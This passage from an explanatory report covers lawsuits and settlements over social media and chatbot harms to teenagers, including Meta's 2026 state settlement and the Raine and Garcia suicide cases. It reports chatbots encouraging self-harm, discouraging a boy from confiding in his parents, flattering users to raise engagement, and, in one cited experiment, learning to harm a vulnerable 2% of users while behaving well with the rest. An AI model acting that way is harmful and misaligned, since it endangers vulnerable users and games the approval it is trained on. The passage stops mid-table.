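The Oklahoma judges also thought they were being asked to make policy, which is the most serious objection to using nuisance law this way. A company can learn from a statute in advance what it must not do, but under nuisance law it finds out only after the trial whether its interference was "unreasonable". Nearly any popular product that makes some people ill will burden public hospitals, so it is hard to say why the reasoning should apply to social media but not to fast food. A judge in another state could also choose a limit of 60 hours, or none. Zweifel-Keegan observes that many of the orders resemble bills before Congress, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, but are often more rigid.

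Biedscheid evidently took this objection seriously. He wrote that rules for industry-wide features were a matter for legislators and the executive, and noted that parliaments, not courts, had made the restrictions in Britain, the European Union and Australia. He said he was largely adopting Meta's own proposals on addictive use. The objection is strongest against the 90-hour limit, because he did not explain where the number came from. It is weaker against nuisance claims in general, because New Mexico's legislature chose broad words for the nuisance statute it passed in 1963, and western states used nuisance law against polluters before there was a federal environmental agency.

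### School districts' claims for their own costs

School districts have brought a different kind of claim, seeking money they say they have spent on counselling and other services because of social media. MediaPost's *Meta Wants Appeals Court To Throw Out Addiction Suits* reported that a federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, allowed their claims to proceed in October 2024 and that Meta appealed, invoking Section 230.

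A school district can put a price on its loss without identifying which students social media harmed, which the students themselves cannot do. Suppose it pays for counselling for 400 students, 21% of whom would not have needed it without social media. Its loss is the cost of counselling about 84 students. But that loss is indirect, because it was the students who used the apps, and the district must still persuade a court that the 21% is right.

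Breathitt County, a rural school district in Kentucky with about 1,600 students, brought the first of these cases to approach trial. It sought more than $60 million for mental health programmes and lessons about online dangers (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*, 2026). It also asked the court to make Meta reduce the addictive features of its products (JURIST, *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children’s mental health*, 2026). The superintendent estimated that he spent about a fifth of his working time on problems related to social media.

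All four companies settled with the Breathitt school district in May 2026, a month before the trial. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube slightly more than $2 million. The total, about $27 million, was more than the district's annual budget and roughly $17,000 per student. The companies had picked Breathitt's case to be tried first, so the settlements surprised many of the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 1,300 other districts had similar lawsuits pending.

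In November YouTube agreed in principle to pay around $3 billion to thousands of districts and to add safeguards for teenagers, according to people quoted in Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The deal depends on a majority of the districts signing. If Meta, TikTok and Snap settled in the same proportions as they did in Breathitt, they would owe about $37 billion between them, but one small district is a poor basis for a forecast. The three companies are due to go to trial in February 2027 against a district in Tucson, Arizona, with about 40,000 students. That trial would be the first to test whether a jury will award a school district money for harm to students it does not have to identify.

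## Meta's 2026 settlement with the US states

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay US states at least $12 billion over ten years and to limit how long and at what hours teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, before the jury reached a verdict. It is a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order and can enforce. Nearly every state signed it, so it covers far more teenagers than the New Mexico judgment of three weeks earlier.

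### Claims that need no injured child

The states sued Meta in October 2023. According to the state attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states alleged that Meta had misled the public about the dangers of its platforms. They also alleged that some of its features were unfair to young users and that it had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on the data of children under 13. Meta said its conduct had been reasonable and lawful throughout.

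None of these claims required the states to identify a child whom Instagram had made ill. A company can break consumer protection law by saying something likely to mislead a reasonable person, and it can break COPPA by knowingly collecting a child's data without telling the parents and getting their consent. Neither violation depends on whether a child later becomes depressed. The unfairness claim was the closest to an injury claim, because the states needed evidence that Meta's features harm teenagers, but evidence about teenagers in general was enough.

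Causation became an issue again when the states sought disgorgement, which makes a defendant hand over what it gained by wrongdoing, whereas damages pay for what a victim lost. The states' expert, Carl Saba, calculated Meta's advertising profits from people who, as teenagers, had averaged more than a given number of hours a day on its platforms. Meta objected that he had not shown that these teenagers would have stayed away if it had behaved differently. This objection applies the but-for test to profits instead of illnesses. That version is easier for a state to meet, because the state needs only a reasonable estimate of the total.

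### The ruling of June 2026

Meta asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to reject the claims without a trial. She declined to reject any of them in her 29 June *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Much of the argument was about the word "addictive". The states had collected more than 100 statements that they considered deceptive, including Meta's 2018 statement to the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. Inside the company, one employee had written "IG is a drug", and a 2019 presentation had described addiction as common on Instagram. Meta argued that its denials could not be false because the two standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction. Gonzalez Rogers replied that people could reasonably take the denials to mean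 that Meta does not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively. On that reading, the states could win without proving that social media addiction is a recognised illness.

Meta also argued that the right to petition the government protected its executives' statements to Congress. The judge found evidence that the company had used the same statements in its public messaging, and ruled that repeating them to Congress did not give them immunity.

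On COPPA, she ruled for the states on one point, finding that Meta had not notified parents or obtained their consent. She called its lack of compliance "obvious". But a jury still had to decide whether the law applied to Meta. It applies only if a service is at least partly directed at children under 13, or if the company actually knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that it is collecting their data.

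The evidence on whether Meta knew about users under 13 was mixed. According to a 2020 internal memo, Meta had given less priority to finding them because knowing about them put its compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". Meta's best reply concerned users who change their date of birth to make themselves under 13. A Meta employee had reported that 70% of these accounts seemed to be involved in fraud, and that their owners wanted Meta to delete the evidence. That is a good reason to doubt that any one of these accounts belonged to a child, but it doesn't explain the other 30%.

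In 2024 Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 limited the unfairness claims to filters that alter people's appearance, tools for restricting time spent on the platforms, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. Engagement ranking was outside the case, as it largely had been in Kaley's.

The trial began on 18 August. It was a bellwether covering four of the states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). In the first week, jurors heard from Instagram's Adam Mosseri and from current and former employees who had designed the platforms or studied how teenagers used them. The case then settled, so no jury decided whether Meta had deceived anyone.

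### What Meta must do

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm between 15 August and 15 June |
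| "Like" counts | Hidden |
| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Feed | Users can choose one that is not personalised |
| Reports of harmful content | Meta must respond to 90% within six hours |

The two hours cover Facebook and Instagram combined. California describes the rule on "like" counts as a ban, while JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says Meta must hide the counts by default, which would let some users turn them back on. Meta must also improve its age checks, remove children under 13, and stop making misleading statements about safety.

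Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on the day the two sides filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). That gave Meta six months, until late February 2027, to change its products. Most of the terms then stay in force for ten years, twice as long as the New Mexico orders.

Some of these terms go beyond what the states could probably have won at trial. Section 230 had left the states able to pursue claims over only three features, and notifications, "like" counts and the feed were not among them. But Meta had agreed to these changes, and a judge can approve a settlement that falls within the general scope of a case.

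The weak point of the time limits is that they are defaults. A parent who is tired of arguing can lift them, and they won't apply to a teenager who has told Instagram she is 19.

### Which total and how many states

News reports valued the deal at $12 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion because they counted different payments. Meta must pay at least $12.19 billion over ten years. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that this rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, though PPC Land puts the maximum at $17.2 billion. Texas made its own deal for just over $1 billion (The Texas Tribune, 2026), which brings the maximum total to about $18 billion.

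The number of states varies because more states settled than had joined the federal lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers's June order lists 29 states as plaintiffs. Others had sued Meta individually, and the settlement also resolves those cases, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. California's list has 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It does not include Texas, New Mexico or Florida.

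California expects to receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion from the settlement. The agreement earmarks much of this for preventing or treating harm that social media causes young people, but the state's legislature and governor will decide how to spend it.

### What the payments do to incentives

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. The table compares that with the settlement's yearly cost, assuming that Meta pays in equal instalments and that it pays Texas over ten years too.

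| | Total | Per year | Share of 2025 revenue | Equivalent in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $12.19 billion | $1.22 billion | 0.6% | 2.2 |
| If rivals join | $17.1 billion | $1.71 billion | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| If rivals join, plus Texas | $18.1 billion | $1.81 billion | 0.9% | 3.3 |

The guaranteed payments each year come to 2% of Meta's profit of about $60 billion. If the conduct the states complained of raised Meta's revenue by more than 0.6%, the company would still have gained more from it than it owes in these payments, but nobody has published the size of any increase. A company deciding whether to behave this way would also have to consider other lawsuits, including, in Meta's case, the thousands of claims from individuals and school districts that this settlement doesn't resolve.

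Meta owes the same $12.19 billion whether teenagers become healthier or sicker over the next ten years, so the payments give it no financial reason to make its feed less harmful. A tax on the hours teenagers spend on its platforms, or a payment that rose with some measure of harm, would give it one.

The time limit changes Meta's incentives only for users who reach it. Once a young user has spent two hours, Meta earns nothing by making them want a third. But if another user spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram, the company still gains by getting them to stay for two hours, and it can use the same feed to do it.

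Meta also values teenagers for the revenue they will bring in later. The June order cites an internal plan to show them fewer advertisements on Instagram's short videos, to get them to use the app more and "maximize long-term revenue growth". A limit that keeps 14-year-olds from forming a habit could therefore cost Meta more than the immediate loss of advertising revenue.

Meta had some reason to worry about compulsive use even without a lawsuit. In its own 2023 research, teenagers who said Instagram interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. Engagement measured over a few weeks would not show the loss of those users.

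### The clause on YouTube and TikTok

Meta pays $4.9 billion of the full $17.1 billion, about 29%, only if its competitors agree to similar terms and payments. Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026) identifies these competitors as TikTok and YouTube. If they agree, Meta's own limits also tighten, with the daily limit falling to one hour and the night block running from 10 pm to 7 am.

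The clause addresses a real problem. Meta (2026) argues that when teenagers face restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another". The company has an interest in saying so, but the 2020 deactivation experiment supports the claim, since people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps. If the night block locks a boy out of Instagram at midnight and he opens TikTok, he gets no extra sleep and Meta loses a user to a competitor. A company that acts alone therefore loses users and may do little good, so companies face the same collective trap as students.

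It is less clear that the clause gives the right companies a reason to act. TikTok and YouTube gain nothing from it. If they stay out, they can pick up the teenagers whom Meta turns away, and if they join, they must restrict their own users and pay. Meta would stop losing teenagers to unrestricted apps, but it would pay $491 million a year and give up a second hour of each teenager's day. That is worthwhile only if Meta is more worried about losing a generation of users to TikTok than about having less of their time.

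The states have the clearest incentive to reach a deal with TikTok and YouTube, because it would bring in those companies' own payments and release another $4.9 billion from Meta. So the clause works mainly by rewarding attorneys general for pursuing the rest of the industry, and the pressure on TikTok and YouTube has to come from the lawsuits.

Both companies have continued to settle since August, but with individual teenagers and, in YouTube's provisional deal, school districts. These deals do not appear to satisfy the clause, which concerns terms and payments like those Meta agreed with the states. TikTok still faces the Tucson trial in February 2027, the month Meta's new limits must be in place.

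### Is it a good deal?

The personalised feed is the most important feature that the settlement leaves in place. Meta's recommendations stay on unless a teenager chooses a feed that is not personalised. Most people keep the default settings, and a teenager who enjoys the recommendations has little reason to switch them off. According to Axios, parents in Texas can make a chronological feed the default, but the 2020 election experiment showed that such a feed is only a partial remedy.

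In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC welcomes the deal as the result of years of pressure, but says that more will be needed to deal with Meta's "abusive underlying data practices". The settlement restricts how long Meta can show teenagers what it predicts they will watch, but does much less about the data it uses to make those predictions.

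New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that the deal omits protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). California's list does not mention chatbots that flirt with children or the recommending of teenagers' accounts to adult strangers, both of which the New Mexico judge addressed. But the deal's limit of two hours a day is tighter than New Mexico's 90 hours a month.

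The states' main argument for settling is that they got these changes immediately and for certain. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised protections "right now, no more waiting", while Meta is appealing against the Los Angeles verdict and had announced an appeal in New Mexico. A jury could have rejected the states' claims, and an appeals court could have extended Section 230 to the few features Gonzalez Rogers had left in the case. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls the deal a "down payment" on a safer industry, which is fair if the other companies follow. But unless they do, teenagers can avoid the limits by opening another app, and the states will have given up their strongest case against the largest defendant to get them.

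### What the auditor would have to measure

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. JURIST reports that the auditor can see relevant company data, systems and records and speak to staff, and will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public. The auditor cannot see privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, so a company that wanted to hide awkward research could try to do so by involving its lawyers in it.

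Meta's earlier tools for limiting time illustrate the risk of judging compliance by counting features. Gonzalez Rogers cited an internal document suggesting that tools such as Quiet Mode and Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". An auditor who checked only that the tools existed would have passed them, so finding out whether harm has fallen would require different measurements.

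| Term | Evidence that Meta installed it | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Share of teenagers' accounts with the limit switched on | Teenagers' total time on all apps and all their accounts |
| Night block | Share of accounts locked at midnight | Hours of sleep |
| Age checks | Number of checks carried out | Share of real teenagers whom Meta still treats as adults |
| Faster responses | Share of reports answered within six hours | Share of teenagers who had a harmful experience in the past week |
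| Hidden "like" counts and banned filters | Whether they have gone | How teenagers feel about their bodies |

Meta already holds some of the data in the last column. The June order mentions internal figures showing that millions of teenagers used its platforms between midnight and 4 am each week, which gives the auditor a starting point for the night block. Meta also has software that predicts which accounts belong to the same person. One employee wrote that it was difficult to defend using these predictions for advertising but not for checking ages. The auditor could use the predictions to see whether teenagers who reach the limit continue on another account.

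But Meta's records don't cover what a teenager does on TikTok or how well she sleeps. To find out, the auditor would have to survey teenagers, including some who have never had an account, and preferably record their phone use with their permission. The surveys would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 16/d² people in each. Leaving Facebook altogether improved adults' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take about 4,400 teenagers per group. If only a third of teenagers benefited that much and the rest not at all, the average effect would be 0.02, and each group would need about 40,000.

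The auditor would also need a comparison group, because teenagers' mental health may improve or worsen for other reasons. Florida is outside the settlement, but a single state makes a poor comparison, since anything else that changed there would distort the result. It would be better for Meta to introduce the limits in randomly chosen counties a few months before the others. Researchers could then compare counties, much as economists compared colleges that got Facebook at different times, and the estimate would include effects on friends and classmates. Comparing whole counties would require even more people than the formula gives. Meta would have to stagger the limits before the deadline in late February 2027, because after that every teenager in the 47 states is supposed to have them.

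## Lawsuits against chatbot makers

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with Google. Since then dozens of families and users, and nine US states, have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. These companies cannot easily argue, as Facebook did, that somebody else wrote the harmful words. But many of the users were already ill or unhappy, and the plaintiffs still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

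### Garcia v. Character Technologies

On 21 May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that early stage, Conway had to assume that the allegations were true, including that Setzer's mental health had declined severely soon after he joined the app.

Garcia's product liability claims did not require proof of carelessness, but they depended on whether an app can be a product, and courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in how the app was built, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Her examples of defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, reads the ruling as treating an entire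 chatbot as a product, but Conway's wording is narrower.

The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction between app and expression illusory, as he did in Kaley's case. His objection is stronger here because a chatbot's tendency to encourage a distressed user exists only in its replies, whereas Character Technologies could add an age check without changing any of them.

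A court could still treat such a tendency as a design defect by comparing how often different versions of a chatbot show it. Suppose two versions start from the same 1,000 opening exchanges with distressed users, and one encourages self-harm in 90 of them and the other in 10. The difference comes from how the company built them, however one judges any particular sentence. Even so, holding the company liable for the worse version would penalise it for what its chatbot says, which raises a First Amendment issue.

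Character Technologies' main defence was free speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", and said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Goldman replies that stringing words together is what speech means, and thinks the open question is who the speaker is. Hilbert describes one argument that there may be no speaker, because engineers who train a model do not know what it will write, whereas people know what they are saying when they speak. Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, which is hard to reconcile with doubting that the output was speech.

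The ruling on Google could affect more companies. Garcia alleged that Google had developed the underlying model, helped integrate it into the app and supplied computing services. Conway allowed the claim that this made Google a component manufacturer. She also thought Google might have known the product was defective, because its employees had warned before the app existed that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. Goldman fears that companies will stop supplying models to other developers if doing so makes them liable for every app. He also notes that Google may have evidence that somebody had dealt with those concerns, which Conway could not consider so early in the case.

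According to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, as part of a package that covered similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. No higher court will therefore review Conway's reasoning, which other judges can adopt but do not have to follow.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

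The parents' central allegation is that OpenAI put continued engagement and session length ahead of Adam's safety. They say that its systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but that the company did not end them (Fortune, 2025). In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

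Both sides can cite the 100 referrals. They show that OpenAI had safeguards and that Adam did not act on the referrals, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation continued. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have done something else after the tenth referral, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent.

Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and cited limits to its liability. Misuse is a weak defence if the company could have foreseen it, and OpenAI had rules for conversations about suicide, so it expected some users to have them. No jury has yet decided the case.

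### The private suits that followed

In February 2026 a California court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

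By December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman. A Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026 filed one of the newest. A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

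A ruling that chatbots are services rather than products would not end the cases, because a company can run a service negligently. Kaley won in Los Angeles without the jury deciding whether Instagram was a product.

Other suits concern violence against third parties. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another case, a woman says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

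That defence resembles the one that succeeded in the Buffalo case, but it depends more on the facts, because a chatbot's maker may have a written account of what a user intends. If the plaintiff can show that the gunman described a plan and that OpenAI's systems flagged it, OpenAI could have foreseen the attack more easily than Meta could have foreseen Gendron's from what he viewed on its feed.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

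On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and of creating a public nuisance. The state also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features to release. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which was on by default, drew users "further and further into engagement".

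On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The main allegation is again that OpenAI deceived people, especially parents, about safety. The states also say the company collected children's data without proper consent, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it tried to increase engagement and make users dependent.

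These suits follow the approach that led to the settlement with Meta. They mainly allege deception, so a user's earlier depression matters much less than it does in *Raine*. But a company that calls its product safe may have a reasonable defence if it also advises users to check its answers.

Nine state courts could reach nine different results, so OpenAI could win most of the cases and still have to change its product. But the states have less bargaining power than those that sued Meta. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, while eight sued OpenAI in October, seven of them Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

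OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". Meta made a similar point about teenagers moving to its competitors. The point supports industry-wide rules, but it is not a defence against a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers.

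### What is easier than in the social media cases

Section 230 gives chatbot makers weaker protection because it covers only information that somebody else provided. A company might still invoke it when its chatbot repeats a web page, but could hardly do so when the chatbot composes advice for one person.

Plaintiffs can also find out more easily what happened. M.P. lost her case over the Charleston shooting without seeing Facebook's records of what Dylann Roof had viewed. A chatbot's log contains the user's words and the replies in order, and families can often find it on a phone or computer. If they cannot, a court may order the company to produce it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who she said was using ChatGPT to plan threats. Within days, a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged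 Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

Chat logs let plaintiffs make specific claims. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam Raine did and discouraged him from telling his family about his thoughts. The centre advised the family's lawyers. A raw count can mislead, since every referral to a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, but the defendant can check the count against the log.

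A log can also make up for weak statistics by providing evidence about the individual case. Suppose chatbots raised the risk of some injury by a factor of 1.2, which gives odds of only 0.2 that a chatbot caused a given case. Suppose also that the log contains an exchange in which the chatbot talks the user out of confiding in his parents. If such exchanges are ten times as common in cases the chatbot caused as in other cases, the odds rise to 2, or a probability of 67%. Nobody has measured either number for a real chatbot, so jurors would have to estimate them from the conversation.

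### What is not easier

The log also preserves evidence for the defence. OpenAI learned of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts from what he typed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit filed in July 2026, in which a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it. Even under the eggshell rule, he must show that the chatbot made him worse, and the log cannot show how he would have fared over the same weeks without the chatbot.

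Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal chain. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to protect that person. A chatbot that discusses suicide with a user for weeks is much more directly involved in the decision than a feed is, but it is unclear whether its maker has such a duty.

Responsibility may also be split among several companies and the user. Hilbert divides the making and use of an AI system into five stages and argues that courts should trace who made the choices at each one. The table matches his stages with claims from these lawsuits.

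| Stage | Who decides | Example from the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Developer | Putting session length ahead of safety |
| Training | Developer | Making a model too agreeable |
| Turning the model into an app | App's maker | Leaving out age checks |
| Conversation | User | Misusing the chatbot, in OpenAI's account |
| Monitoring after release | Developer and app's maker | Detecting danger but continuing to talk |

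OpenAI occupies four of the five stages for ChatGPT, so it can blame only the user. In *Garcia*, Google and Character Technologies could have blamed each other. Hilbert's scheme helps identify the defendants but does not determine how much each should pay, which he lists as one of the gaps in present law.

### Two California laws

California passed two relevant laws in October 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. If a clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice, neither the clinic nor the company that built the chatbot can defend itself by saying that the software acted on its own.

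The law expressly still allows other defences, including evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the fault of other people or companies. OpenAI relies on these defences, arguing that Adam Raine was already ill and that he misused the product. It has not argued that ChatGPT acted independently. AB 316 therefore removes a possible defence for makers of more autonomous systems, but it would change little in the present cases.

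Senate Bill 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a company uses only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
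- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a human
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for those minors
- report their crisis referrals to the state each year from July 2027.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction and for either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum matters for small harms because a lawyer who would refuse a $28 claim might bring 10,000 claims of $1,000 each, worth $10 million together. But each person still needs an injury that resulted from the violation, and it is hard to prove that a missed reminder caused anything. An operator can also comply fully while its chatbot flatters everyone. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that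 encourage engagement, but legislators removed that restriction before the bill passed.

### How many users are in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI published estimates of distress among its roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
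| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

A year later, Hilbert applies the first rate to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. This estimate updates the number of users but not the rate, which may have changed as the models changed.

Small errors in detection can distort rates this low. If 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's method found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, it would report 0.07%, and most of the people it counted would show no such signs. The method could also miss people who never mention their symptoms. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low. Hilbert says that every report of harm from AI is a minimum because nobody tracks such harm systematically, which may be true of reported injuries but is not necessarily true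 of these estimates.

A larger problem is that a prevalence figure does not measure an effect. Some people would plan suicide in any week with or without a chatbot, and some turn to a chatbot because they are in distress. The effect depends on how many of the 1.2 million would have been in that state anyway, which no one can work out from OpenAI's figures. Each row below is consistent with those figures.

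| Users in that state if ChatGPT did not exist | Relative risk | Effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.2 | 200,000 extra cases |
| 1.2 million | 1.0 | no overall effect |
| 1.5 million | 0.8 | 300,000 fewer cases |

Even if the last row were true, OpenAI could still be responsible for particular deaths, because a chatbot could help many people and harm others. But it would then be a mistake to count all 1.2 million people as victims.

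The figures are more useful for proving what the company knew. After publishing them, OpenAI could hardly claim that it could not foresee suicidal users. The same post offered evidence that a safer design was possible. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. A plaintiff could ask why the company had not made that improvement earlier, although OpenAI set the standard for the test and used an automated grader.

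### A trial of chatbot use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial run with researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

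The assigned versions made little consistent difference. However, people who chose to use the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The second finding has attracted more attention, but it is only a correlation. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the explanation may be that lonely people talk to chatbots for longer.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. It could easily have missed small differences between versions, too. By the usual formula, a trial needs 16/d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. With about 327 people in each of the three text and voice groups, that difference is about 0.22. Leaving Facebook changed people's emotional state by less than half that much, and this trial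 would probably have missed an effect that small from a more engaging voice.

### Mild harm to millions of people

Nearly all the private suits concern death, psychosis or another severe breakdown. Suppose that flattering advice also leads 1% of 900 million weekly users to fall out permanently with a friend they would otherwise have forgiven. None of those nine million lost friendships would give anybody a claim for damages. A user who slowly gets worse at judging arguments may never notice, and has no claim either.

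The states could in principle add such losses together. Florida says that users "have lost critical thinking skills", and the October suits also mention harm to critical thinking. The nuisance claim lets Florida seek a remedy for the whole population, as New Mexico did against Meta. But New Mexico had an expert who estimated what share of teenagers' mental health problems came from social media, and nobody has produced a comparable estimate of chatbots' effect on judgement. Florida may find it easier to win on misleading advertisements, which would not require such an estimate.

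The private suits give OpenAI strong reasons to detect users in crisis and treat them more carefully, which could save lives. They give it much less reason to change how it treats everyone else. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained on user approval learned to harm a vulnerable 2% of users and behave properly with the rest. A company that responds mainly to lawsuits over deaths could produce the reverse, a chatbot that is careful with the most vulnerable users but still flatters the rest.

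## European Union law: duties to assess risk and liability for software

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to look for and reduce harm without waiting for a victim to sue. In May 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, fined the Chinese shopping site Temu €200 million for assessing its risks badly. People who want compensation must still prove an injury of their own. A revised EU directive makes that somewhat easier from 9 December 2026, partly because it treats software as a product.

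### What the largest platforms must do

The duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These companies must deal with systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks that arise from how a service is built or used. Under the DSA, these include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and mental well-being.

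| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
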